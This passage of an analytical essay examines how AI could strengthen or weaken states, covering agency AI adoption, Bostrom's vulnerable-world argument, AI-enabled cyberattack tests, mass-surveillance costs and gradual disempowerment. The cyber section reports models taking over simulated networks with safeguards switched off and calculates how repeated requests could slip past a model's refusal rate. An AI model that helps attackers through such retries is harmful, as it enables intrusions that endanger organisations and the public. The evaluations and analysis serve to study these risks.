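American agencies are adopting AI quickly from a low starting point. In 2023 the federal government's first inventories listed more than 1,000 uses, mostly for collecting information, summarising it or helping officials make decisions. None involved agents that carried out varied, complex tasks on their own. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text and images, rose from 32 to 282. A small experiment counts the same as a system used by thousands of staff, so these totals measure interest better than results.

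Pew's web data suggest that government is well behind business in at least one ordinary use of AI, writing web pages. In early 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with about 1% of .gov pages. The .gov figure comes from only 669 pages, about five of which showed the signs, and agencies may have good reasons to write their own public notices. Still, the share of .com pages with these signs has risen almost ninefold since 2022, while the .gov share has not clearly grown since 2024.

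Government agencies can often get access to AI easily. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each federal agency a year of its business version of ChatGPT for $1. How an agency acts on the results can matter more. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI model identified fraudulent companies. Inspectors visited and confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting against them because it had no clear procedure. Of the four steps of enforcement, AI had improved observation and identification, but the department failed at the next one.

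Delays in buying AI models could leave governments more exposed to cyberattacks, because criminals don't have to wait for a purchasing decision before downloading comparable ones. Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in May 2026, and the committee said afterwards that federal cyber defenders urgently needed access to advanced American models to find and fix weaknesses.

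A government doesn't need to keep up everywhere, however. The IRS collects most of its revenue through employers, and checking wages against their reports takes little intelligence. Better AI would help the IRS most with business partnerships and the tax returns of high earners, where Hammond expects AI accountants to cause the most trouble. The agency's automated audits concentrate on low-income workers who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for software that follows fixed rules. More capable models could also examine complicated returns, and could increase audits of wealthy taxpayers in the years when Hammond expects audits to collapse. But those taxpayers' accountants can start using a new model the day it comes out, while the IRS has to buy it, test it and train its auditors first.

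## Could small groups become too dangerous for any state to police?

Several writers think technology will let small groups, or even individuals, kill on a scale that once took an army, and that governments will be unable to keep people alive as a result. People have less reason to obey a government that cannot do so. These writers start from a seventeenth-century argument about why anyone should obey a state.

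### Obedience in exchange for protection

In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people accept a ruler to be safe from one another and from foreign enemies. Without one, everyone would be at war with their neighbours, and nobody could count on keeping property or leaving it to their children. Subjects therefore owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them. Once he cannot, they may defend themselves, because nobody can sign away the right to self-defence. They may also obey someone else who protects them. A soldier captured in war, for example, may promise to obey his captor in return for his life.

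Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from friends, and that people therefore needed a power "able to overawe them all". But a killer with a sword could attack only a few people before someone stopped him. Modern writers who use this argument think new weapons could remove that limit.

### Anyone against anyone

Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the national-security site Lawfare, revived the argument in *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2* (2013). He worried about what he called technologies of mass empowerment, which civilians develop for ordinary purposes. The knowledge and parts are widely available, beginners can start cheaply, and police struggle to trace attacks. Nuclear weapons don't fit this description because governments developed them in secret and they need rare materials. Wittes thought networked computers and the life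 sciences already fit it, and that robotics soon would.

Wittes developed the idea with Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor. *The Future of Violence* (Wittes and Blum, 2015) describes a world of "many-to-many" threats and defences, in which many people can attack and be attacked, and companies and universities control much of the defence. One of its cases is a Californian who tricked women and girls into installing software that recorded them through their webcams, then blackmailed them. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. Had he worked from a country unwilling or unable to extradite him, American police might have observed the crime and even identified him but been unable to arrest him. At the book's launch, Blum said that the nation state's existence was "in peril", according to *All Cybersecurity All the Time, Part II*, a report by CIMA, a group that supports independent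 media.

Émile Torres, a scholar of global catastrophes, went further in the Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019). Torres measures the danger by the ratio of killers to people killed. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people release 10 million tiny armed drones from trucks. If a tenth of the drones find a target, three people will have killed a million. Torres argues that states cannot do the job that justifies them if anyone can attack anyone from anywhere, and finds it hard to see how the state system could avoid becoming obsolete.

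Russell's attackers have to buy their drones, so a government could stop them by supervising the manufacturers. With a nanofactory, attackers could make the drones themselves, but they would still need a lot of material. If each drone weighed five grams, 10 million would weigh 50 tonnes, which is more than 11 years' output from the household machine that Freitas imagined. A company piping feedstock to homes could notice an order that large. Germs and computer programs are harder to police because they can copy themselves, so an attacker can start with very little.

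Torres also concludes too quickly that people no longer need a state that fails to protect them. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and its government came out stronger, partly because the alternative was German rule. Hobbes expected people to transfer their obedience to someone who could protect them, so a state that protects its subjects badly may keep them if nobody else would protect them better. Torres suggests replacing the state with a superintelligent machine designed to govern fairly, but calls the idea fantastical. Torres also accepts that defensive technology might stay ahead of offensive technology, in which case few attacks would succeed.

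### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom made a more careful argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the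 survivors live under constant police raids.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

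1. States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems, especially when their vital security interests conflict.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

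By this standard, every existing state is semi-anarchic. A state can meet Weber's standard despite some robberies, and Hobbes's despite some murders, but to meet Bostrom's it would have to stop almost everyone who tried to commit a serious crime. Bostrom doesn't claim that the world needs such states. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

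Some of the vulnerabilities he describes come from states with a reason to strike first, from many people each doing slight damage, or from accidents. The one that concerns small groups, which he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation. If a technology is destructive enough, it can meet this definition without being very easy to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same effort could release a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough to cause the devastation he describes.

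Bostrom thinks a state could reduce some of these risks by creating points of control. For example, a country could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This stops working once the ingredients are everywhere, like the glass in his story. For that case, he proposes constant surveillance of the whole population.

### How many attempts would succeed?

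Suppose 10 million people could cause a catastrophe, and one in a million of them tries each year. That makes 10 attempts a year. If the police stop 99% of them, an average of 0.1 succeed each year, or one every ten years. If r attempts succeed in an average year, the chance that none succeed in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to one half when t is about 0.69/r. When r is 0.1, that takes just under seven years.

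| Share of attempts stopped | Average gap between successes | Even chance of a success within | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 years | 7 years | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 69 years | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 years | 690 years | 10% |
| 99.999% | 10,000 years | 6,900 years | 1% |

Most police work falls far short of these rates. Iran's search for Starlink terminals is one example, although any police force would put far more effort into preventing a mass killing.

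All the inputs are guesses. Nobody can count the people able to use a weapon that doesn't exist, and the answer depends heavily on that number. If only 10,000 people had the ability, there would be one attempt a century, and even with no policing, the chance of a catastrophe would take 69 years to reach 50%. Restricting a technology to a thousandth of the people who could otherwise use it would therefore reduce the risk as much as stopping 99.9% of attempts.

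The rate of one attempt per million people per year is just as uncertain. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but that is a share of the population, not the yearly rate of attempts used in the table. At that lower bound, a group of 10 million would contain 10 such people. If each tried once, and new people replaced the whole group every 40 years, there would be one attempt every four years. If 99% of attempts were stopped, it would take about 280 years, instead of seven, to reach an even chance that one had succeeded.

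Airline pilots provide a rough check, because each could kill a hundred or more people at will. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for at least three airliner crashes since 1994, in Morocco, Namibia and France, and suspect it in several more. If about 250,000 airline pilots were working in an average year, the rate is around 0.4 cases per million pilots per year, or perhaps twice that if the suspected cases are included. One in a million is therefore not absurd, although airlines screen their pilots, and someone who wants to die may not want to kill millions of strangers.

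Few people who are able to do great harm want to do it. Most people with that ability today spent years in training, where teachers and colleagues had a chance to notice something wrong. AI could let people gain the ability without that training. This group might include a higher share of attackers, though their inexperience might make them easier to catch. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum had plenty of money and trained chemists, yet its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

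The table also counts every successful attack as a catastrophe without specifying its size. If each one destroyed a city of five million people, reaching Bostrom's 15% would take about 250 attacks, or 2,500 years at one every ten years. People might lose faith in their government long before then, but the arithmetic supports his hypothesis only if single attacks kill far more people or if one attack inspires many others. Bostrom expects some imitation, since an attack would show everyone what was possible.

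Reducing the number of willing attackers helps less than it might seem. In the arithmetic above, halving it doubles the wait for an even chance of a success, from 7 to 14 years. Bostrom considers whether civilisation is devastated at all, and estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall in each of six ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million. On a logarithmic scale, halving the number of willing attackers covers only about 0.3 of one range, so it prevents devastation in about 5% of the possible cases. With three ranges, the figure is 10%.

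### What AI already does for attackers

AI is already increasing the number of people who could carry out a serious cyberattack. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, the British minister Liz Kendall wrote that the worst attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that this "is now shifting" (Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*).

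Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It then spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the harder test too.

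According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of a fictional company's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models had no passwords and no instructions beyond the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the models did original security research along the way. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

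The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most companies use. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

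Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no human help, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Haigh also thought many real networks were less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided.

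Anyone seeking this kind of help from OpenAI's own service would have to get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can ask again, and if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight tries would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so eight suspicious requests might get the attacker banned. Someone running an open-weight model at home has no account that OpenAI can ban, though, and Haigh expects such models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

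Breaking into a company is still a long way from killing millions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard cyber challenges but none in the most difficult group. Real-world attacks have so far changed less than the test scores. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the review of 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which covered 337 incidents. Most successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency saw no AI use that made a new class of attack possible. However, Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the agency expects AI attacks on essential services such as power and water by 2028, mostly using existing methods on a larger scale.

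Biology matters more for Bostrom's hypothesis because a disease can spread by itself. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (DSIT, 2025) found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was once beyond them. Models have improved a great deal since then. But making and using a biological weapon would take many more skills than a single laboratory task, and each extra stage gives the police another chance to notice.

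### Whether defence can keep up

The same skills can help defenders. When AISI had AI models look for weaknesses in a cloud computing system, one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by chaining together five steps that routine checks would probably have missed. Finding this attack cost under £150, roughly the same as a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in the attack test. In two pilot projects, the British government has used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

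Defenders of software have a large advantage because they can examine their own systems before anyone attacks and copy a repair to every user at almost no cost. They lose much of this advantage when users are slow to install the repair. If 95% of 10,000 organisations installed a repair within a day, an attacker could still choose among the other 500. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defences, while those with old equipment and little money become more attractive targets. It now advises repairing weaknesses within hours instead of days, which may be impossible for a hospital with 20-year-old machines.

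Torres's suggestion that defence might stay ahead is most plausible for software, where defenders can find weaknesses first, and least plausible for weapons that work on people's bodies. Software can be updated overnight, but vaccines take months to make and distribute, and a new disease can spread in the meantime. Bostrom suspects that there may be no technology that can protect people against nuclear weapons. Drexler hoped that automated "active shields" would stop hostile machines, but nobody has built one.

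### Why the state might survive

Wittes and Blum accept much of the same argument from Hobbes as Torres, but want states to adapt. They think only states have both the ability to disrupt and deter attackers and a reason to cooperate across borders. A hostile 2015 review of their book, *The Future of Violence*, quoted them as "not ready to give up on the state" and complained that the state could neither understand nor cope with the new threats. Hobbes's premise also gives governments a reason to seek more power. If a state loses its claim to obedience when it fails to protect people, its leaders will want whatever powers protection seems to require.

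According to American University's *Book Review*, Wittes and Blum want more surveillance of computer networks, which they compare to the patrols Rome put on its roads after robbers started using them. They would also require manufacturers to build in safety features, as carmakers do with airbags, and hold software companies liable for some of the harm their products allow. These last two measures depend on companies that a government can find, so they would do little about a free program or a weapon made at home. Wittes and Blum argue that good security can increase liberty, since airport screening lets people fly without fear, but that depends on whether officials use what they learn only for security.

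Their proposals are weakest on attackers abroad. According to the same review, they want more international policing but don't explain how it could go beyond bodies such as Interpol, which mainly help national forces communicate. Suppose 99% of the 10 million capable people live in countries that stop 99.9% of attempts, and the other 1% live in countries that stop none. The well-policed countries would let through about 0.01 attacks a year and the others 0.1. The world would have an even chance of a catastrophe within about six years, instead of 69.

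Krasner's estimate of how many states lack effective sovereignty suggests that 1% may be optimistic. A powerful country that wanted to protect its people from such weapons would have a strong reason to police some other states, with or without their consent. It might keep its internal sovereignty, but the internal sovereignty of the states it policed would depend on what it allowed.

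## Can AI let a state watch everyone?

To stop 99.9% of the people who try to build a weapon at home, a state would have to know what nearly everyone was doing. In the past, that would have taken far too many watchers. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, probably came closest. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180, and roughly 180,000 part-time informers. It still heard only a small part of what East Germans said, because a person needs an hour to listen to an hour of conversation.

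AI could remove that limit because it can watch people without human watchers. This is the main reason to doubt that new technology will weaken states, since governments tend to grow when monitoring gets cheaper. Hammond accepted part of this argument, though he expected liberal governments to lose ground overall. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he described monitoring costs as one of the main influences on a government's size. AI might let regulators write much more detailed rules, because they could check things they cannot see now. They might also need fewer offices and staff, because software would do the checking. Hammond's evidence came from nineteenth-century railways.

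### Railways, telegraphs and federal offices

The early US government had trouble controlling its own officials. Customs collectors sometimes undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports and earn more fees. Inspectors typically visited each branch of the Land Office only once a year, so staff had time to hide fraud. Leaders in Washington coped by hiring people they or their friends trusted, but the number of such people was limited.

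Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, tested whether faster travel changed this. They digitised federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905, leaving out soldiers and postal workers, and located about 300,000 employees' workplaces as precisely as they could. They then estimated the travel time between Washington and each county in every decade as the railways spread.

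Railways also made places richer, which gave the government more to tax there. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties that had similar amounts of new track and similar gains in access to markets, but different gains in speed to Washington. For example, Adams and Medina counties in Ohio got no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved about equally. But in the 1840s, lines built elsewhere shortened the journey to Washington by 20% from Medina and only 4% from Adams, while in the 1850s the journey from Adams shortened more.

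When travel time fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it varied), the chance that a county had federal employees rose by 10 percentage points, from an average of about 31%. If travel times had stayed at 1820 levels, about 400 fewer counties would have had federal employees in the early 1900s, a drop of 24%. Faster travel to New York, Chicago and other large cities had no such effect, so general economic growth is unlikely to explain the increase.

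The details also suggest that monitoring mattered. Faster travel increased the number of managers and clerks, whose work is hard to judge from a distance, but had no clear effect on other jobs. It helped tax offices spread more than it helped other offices. Clerks and managers in well-connected counties kept their jobs longer. After the Civil War, Southerners, whom Washington had reason to distrust, held a larger share of the jobs in these counties.

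The telegraph is a closer comparison for AI because it carried only information. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Mastrorocco and Teso (2023) studied its spread between 1844 and 1852. Each additional place with a telegraph in a county was associated with roughly 8% more federal clerks and staff turnover about 5 percentage points lower. But the telegraph did not make the government more likely to move into a county where it had no staff. Mastrorocco and Teso call these results suggestive, partly because a telegraph line gave a town equally fast contact with every other city on the network, not just Washington.

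Both studies are about a government watching its own officials. Hammond's argument also requires that cheaper surveillance of citizens would make a government stronger, which is plausible but doesn't follow directly from these studies. A closely supervised customs officer still had to open the crates. Railways also led the government to hire more people, whereas AI might let it do more surveillance with fewer staff.

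### What it would cost to listen to everyone

The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated in 2007 that people speak about 16,000 words a day. A larger 2025 analysis by Mehl and others found lower averages, about 13,300 for women and 12,000 for men. At 12,700 words a day, or about 17,000 tokens, each person would produce 6.2 million tokens a year.

In 2025 OpenAI charged 5 cents for every million tokens that its cheapest GPT-5 model read. At that price, reading everything one person said would cost about 31 cents a year. The much more capable standard GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens, or just under $8 per person a year. Even with the older estimate of 16,000 words a day and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading the speech of 100 million people would cost about $80 million a year.

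Turning the speech into text would cost much more. At 150 words a minute, a day's 12,700 words take about 85 minutes to say. OpenAI's cheaper transcription service cost about 0.3 cents a minute in 2025, which comes to $93 per person per year. A government could probably cut this a good deal by running free transcription software on its own computers.

The table gives the yearly cost for 100 million people. It assumes that human staff cost $50,000 a year, or $25 an hour.

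| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by a cheap model | 5 cents per million tokens | $31 million |
| Reading by a stronger model | $1.25 per million tokens | $770 million |
| Microphones | $50 each, lasting five years | $1 billion |
| Transcription | 0.3 cents a minute | $9.3 billion |
| A staff as large as the Stasi's for the population | 1 officer per 180 people | $28 billion |
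| People listening to every word | 85 minutes per person per day | $1.3 trillion |

The machines would cost around $10 billion in total, less than 1% of the cost of human listeners. It would also be impossible to recruit the nearly 18 million people needed to listen for eight hours every day. The estimate leaves out storage, background noise, people who take off their microphones, and the officers who would follow up what the machines found. Reading emails and text messages would be much cheaper than listening because they need no transcription.

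### Bostrom's wearable tag

Bostrom imagined a more thorough system in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis." Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would classify what the wearer was doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looked suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would watch the recording. The officer could ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People could take off the tag only in places with enough sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

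He calculated that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He assumed that price and didn't estimate the cost of the parts. At that price, monitoring 100 million people would cost $14 billion a year, which is close to the estimate for sound alone, so video would have to be cheap. Officers might not add much to the cost. If each wearer set off one alert a month and an officer spent two minutes on it, the system would need about 20,000 officers, compared with more than 500,000 at the Stasi's ratio.

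Bostrom thought the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime. He acknowledged that it could also protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". His claim applied only if a very destructive technology became easy to make, and he thought the world would then also need strong international cooperation.

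The tag also requires a state that is already strong. To watch everyone this way, a government would first have to make everyone wear one, including the people with the most reason to refuse.

### Evidence from China

Nobody has built Bostrom's system, but Chinese police have bought facial recognition on a large scale. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such purchases reduce unrest. The study used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

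Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. The places with the most AI are therefore often the places with the most protests, which makes a simple comparison between places misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, because rain, thunder and other conditions affect whether people protest on a given day, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI.

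A one-standard-deviation increase in police purchases of facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, which fits the idea that surveillance had been limited by the need for people to watch the footage. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

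The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the basic analysis the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The records of unrest come from news reports, and places that buy surveillance may censor more news. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, threats and public demands, which differ in how sensitive censors find them, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole effect. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

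Police departments in China that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some evidence that AI can replace human watchers. But China already had a large police force to act on what the AI detected, so a weak state might get much less from the same software.

Better information can also change how a dictatorship treats its people. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a ruler who can't identify dangerous opponents may try to keep everyone content with public services. If surveillance identifies them, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times, and found that it led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods, which can leave even people who are never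 arrested worse off.

Surveillance may also change the behaviour of people who have no thought of rebelling. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that it makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely by leading them to monitor themselves and each other. They also argue that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of disobeying. A government that wanted the effect to last would have to keep punishing people.

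The state would also have a reason to keep the purpose of its surveillance vague. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combined a survey with 50 interviews in 10 Chinese localities, found that people thought less of digital control when they knew the state used it for repression.

Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found that systems under very different governments shared some weaknesses, such as police use of data collected by other agencies and rules too weak to deter misuse. In some systems, responsibility was split among so many companies and agencies that nobody was clearly accountable for mistakes. The six cases can't show how common these problems are, but they are a reason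 to doubt that elections alone would prevent them.

### Why most alarms about rare crimes would be false

Suppose 100 people in a population of 100 million are planning a mass killing, and an AI system reviews everyone once a year. If it catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

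Police could still cope with that many alerts. If each took one officer a week to investigate, about 2,200 officers could get through them all in a year. But if the system judged each person every day with the same error rate, it would produce 36.5 million false alarms a year, and the police would need nearly 800,000 officers. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of judgements the system makes.

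A second check with the same accuracy could reduce the 100,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 of the plotters. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a chemistry teacher who writes thrillers, along with thousands of other people with unusual jobs or hobbies.

Frightened governments might lock people up without waiting for the second check. Bostrom thought that if a few great cities had already been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system in this example would flag a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

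The same system's alerts would be right much more often for common offences. If 1% of 50 million households make something illegal at home, as in the earlier example, it would correctly flag 495,000 households and wrongly flag about 49,500, so 91% of its alerts would be right. This is awkward for anyone who supports mass surveillance only as a defence against catastrophe, because a system built for that purpose would work far better for enforcing everyday rules.

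### What the machines would miss

Encryption would hide many conversations from a government that monitored only the network. The government could instead put its software on phones, where messages are decrypted for the user to read, or block services it couldn't read, as Iran did when it shut down the internet. If it ordered phone makers to install this software, it would cover most people's phones. People who took the trouble to use other devices would escape it, including some of the people the government most wanted to find.

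Homes are harder to watch than streets, partly for legal reasons. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a heat sensor at a house and found signs of marijuana-growing lamps. The US Supreme Court ruled that they needed a warrant. A home factory would also give off heat, so the ruling would limit one of the simplest ways to find it. In 1986, Drexler warned about cheap sensors small enough to enter a house unnoticed. These would remove the practical obstacle to watching homes, but police would still face the legal one.

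Legal limits on the government don't necessarily keep people's lives private, though. Hammond pointed out that employers and data brokers face fewer of them. American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant. A speaker or doorbell camera that people install for convenience can record the same things as one that police install.

A nanofactory that worked from bulk chemicals would leave no record of suspicious purchases like the one that led investigators to the Brooklyn gun-maker. The nanofactory's user might still reveal himself by searching for designs, asking an AI model for help or talking to a friend. But if he already had the design file, worked alone and told no one, an AI monitoring communications would have almost nothing to analyse. Only a camera in the room or the nanofactory's own records would be likely to expose him.

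### Seeing is not the same as compelling

AI mainly helps a state observe and identify offenders, and the last two steps of enforcement can still fail.

In August 2019 a woman told police in Nashville, Tennessee, that her boyfriend was building bombs in his camper van. Officers knocked at his house, but nobody answered, and they never got inside. On Christmas Day 2020 he blew up the van in the city centre, killing himself, injuring several other people and disrupting phone services across the region. The police had received an accurate warning 16 months earlier, including the bomb-maker's name. More surveillance might have given them grounds for a search warrant, but an officer would still have had to apply for it.

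Officials may also ignore alerts, as the tax department did when its AI model correctly identified fake companies. Or they may trust the machine too much. Sania and colleagues found that people who operated AI systems often didn't follow the rules meant to give a human the final say, which made that protection meaningless. AI could help with both problems by recording what each official did with each alert. This would do for a modern government what the railways did for Washington, and might strengthen it more than watching citizens would.

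Good information can make a small amount of force much more effective. In the earlier example of home inspections, 10,000 visits a year gave each offender only a 0.02% chance of getting caught. If AI identified all 500,000 offending households, the same number of visits would reach 2% of them, which is 100 times the original rate and four times the rate needed to deter people who cared only about money. Inspectors could then concentrate on the offenders who weren't deterred.

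Surveillance deters only people who fear the penalty and believe that the state will impose it. It does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and it can fail completely when too many people disobey at once. The Stasi followed the protest movement in Leipzig closely in 1989 and had informers inside it. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city anyway, and the thousands of police and soldiers waiting nearby let them pass.

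## Would a state still need its citizens' cooperation?

In Leipzig, a handful of officials had to decide whether to attack the marchers, but thousands of police and soldiers would have had to carry out the order. East Germany's rulers could not keep power without them or the workers who kept the economy running. Three years before the march, Drexler had asked what states would do once machines could replace police, soldiers and workers.

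### Drexler's two kinds of state

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler observed that most people are workers, children who will become workers, or adults raising those children. Most workers make, move or grow things. Assemblers, the self-copying molecular machines he proposed, would do that work instead. Advanced AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even political leaders. A state with both technologies could build intelligent robots, which could also serve as soldiers. It could then prosper without some of its people, or in principle without any.

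Drexler thought a state could use advanced AI and molecular manufacturing to control people more closely. AI could listen to everyone, and molecular devices could sedate or alter whole populations. A state that no longer needed people could also get rid of them.

Drexler expected the outcome to depend on whether the state existed to serve its people or to use them. Democracies, roughly speaking, exist to serve them. A democracy with these machines would no longer need people as officials or taxpayers, and he thought some of the results might be welcome. A state that existed to use people would lose its main reason to keep them alive. Totalitarian governments killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, even though they needed workers and mass killing was expensive and hard to organise. The new machines would remove both obstacles. He concluded that an oppressive state must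 not be the first to develop them.

His argument is weakest on democracies, because he assumed that a state that serves its people would keep serving them after it stopped needing them, an assumption later writers doubt.

### Taxpayers, police and officials

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments look after people because people can vote or protest and because governments need their work. The need for work may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every state so far has depended on it. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

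AI could reduce a state's need for its citizens' cooperation in several parts of government. If AI companies produced most of a country's wealth, the government could tax them instead of its citizens. Automated police and soldiers would have no relatives in a crowd and would not refuse orders out of sympathy for it. Officials now use their own judgement when they apply the law, and AI could take over that work. It might also write laws too complicated for people to understand without its help.

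Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a tyrant, because governments would have ordinary reasons for each step, such as saving money, reducing corruption or keeping up with a rival's army. Citizens might enjoy safer streets and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Eventually the politicians might lose control too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well since 2025, but voters may still not let governments automate everything they can.

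AI could remove a government's financial incentive to fund schools. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and collects an extra $300,000 in tax over that child's working life, a net gain of $150,000. If AI takes most of the jobs and the extra tax falls to $30,000, the government loses $120,000 on every pupil.

Voters could still insist on schools even if the state didn't need their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This is good evidence that people can keep some political power without being economically useful to the state. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, so their example can't show how a government would treat its people if it needed none of them.

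### What oil states suggest

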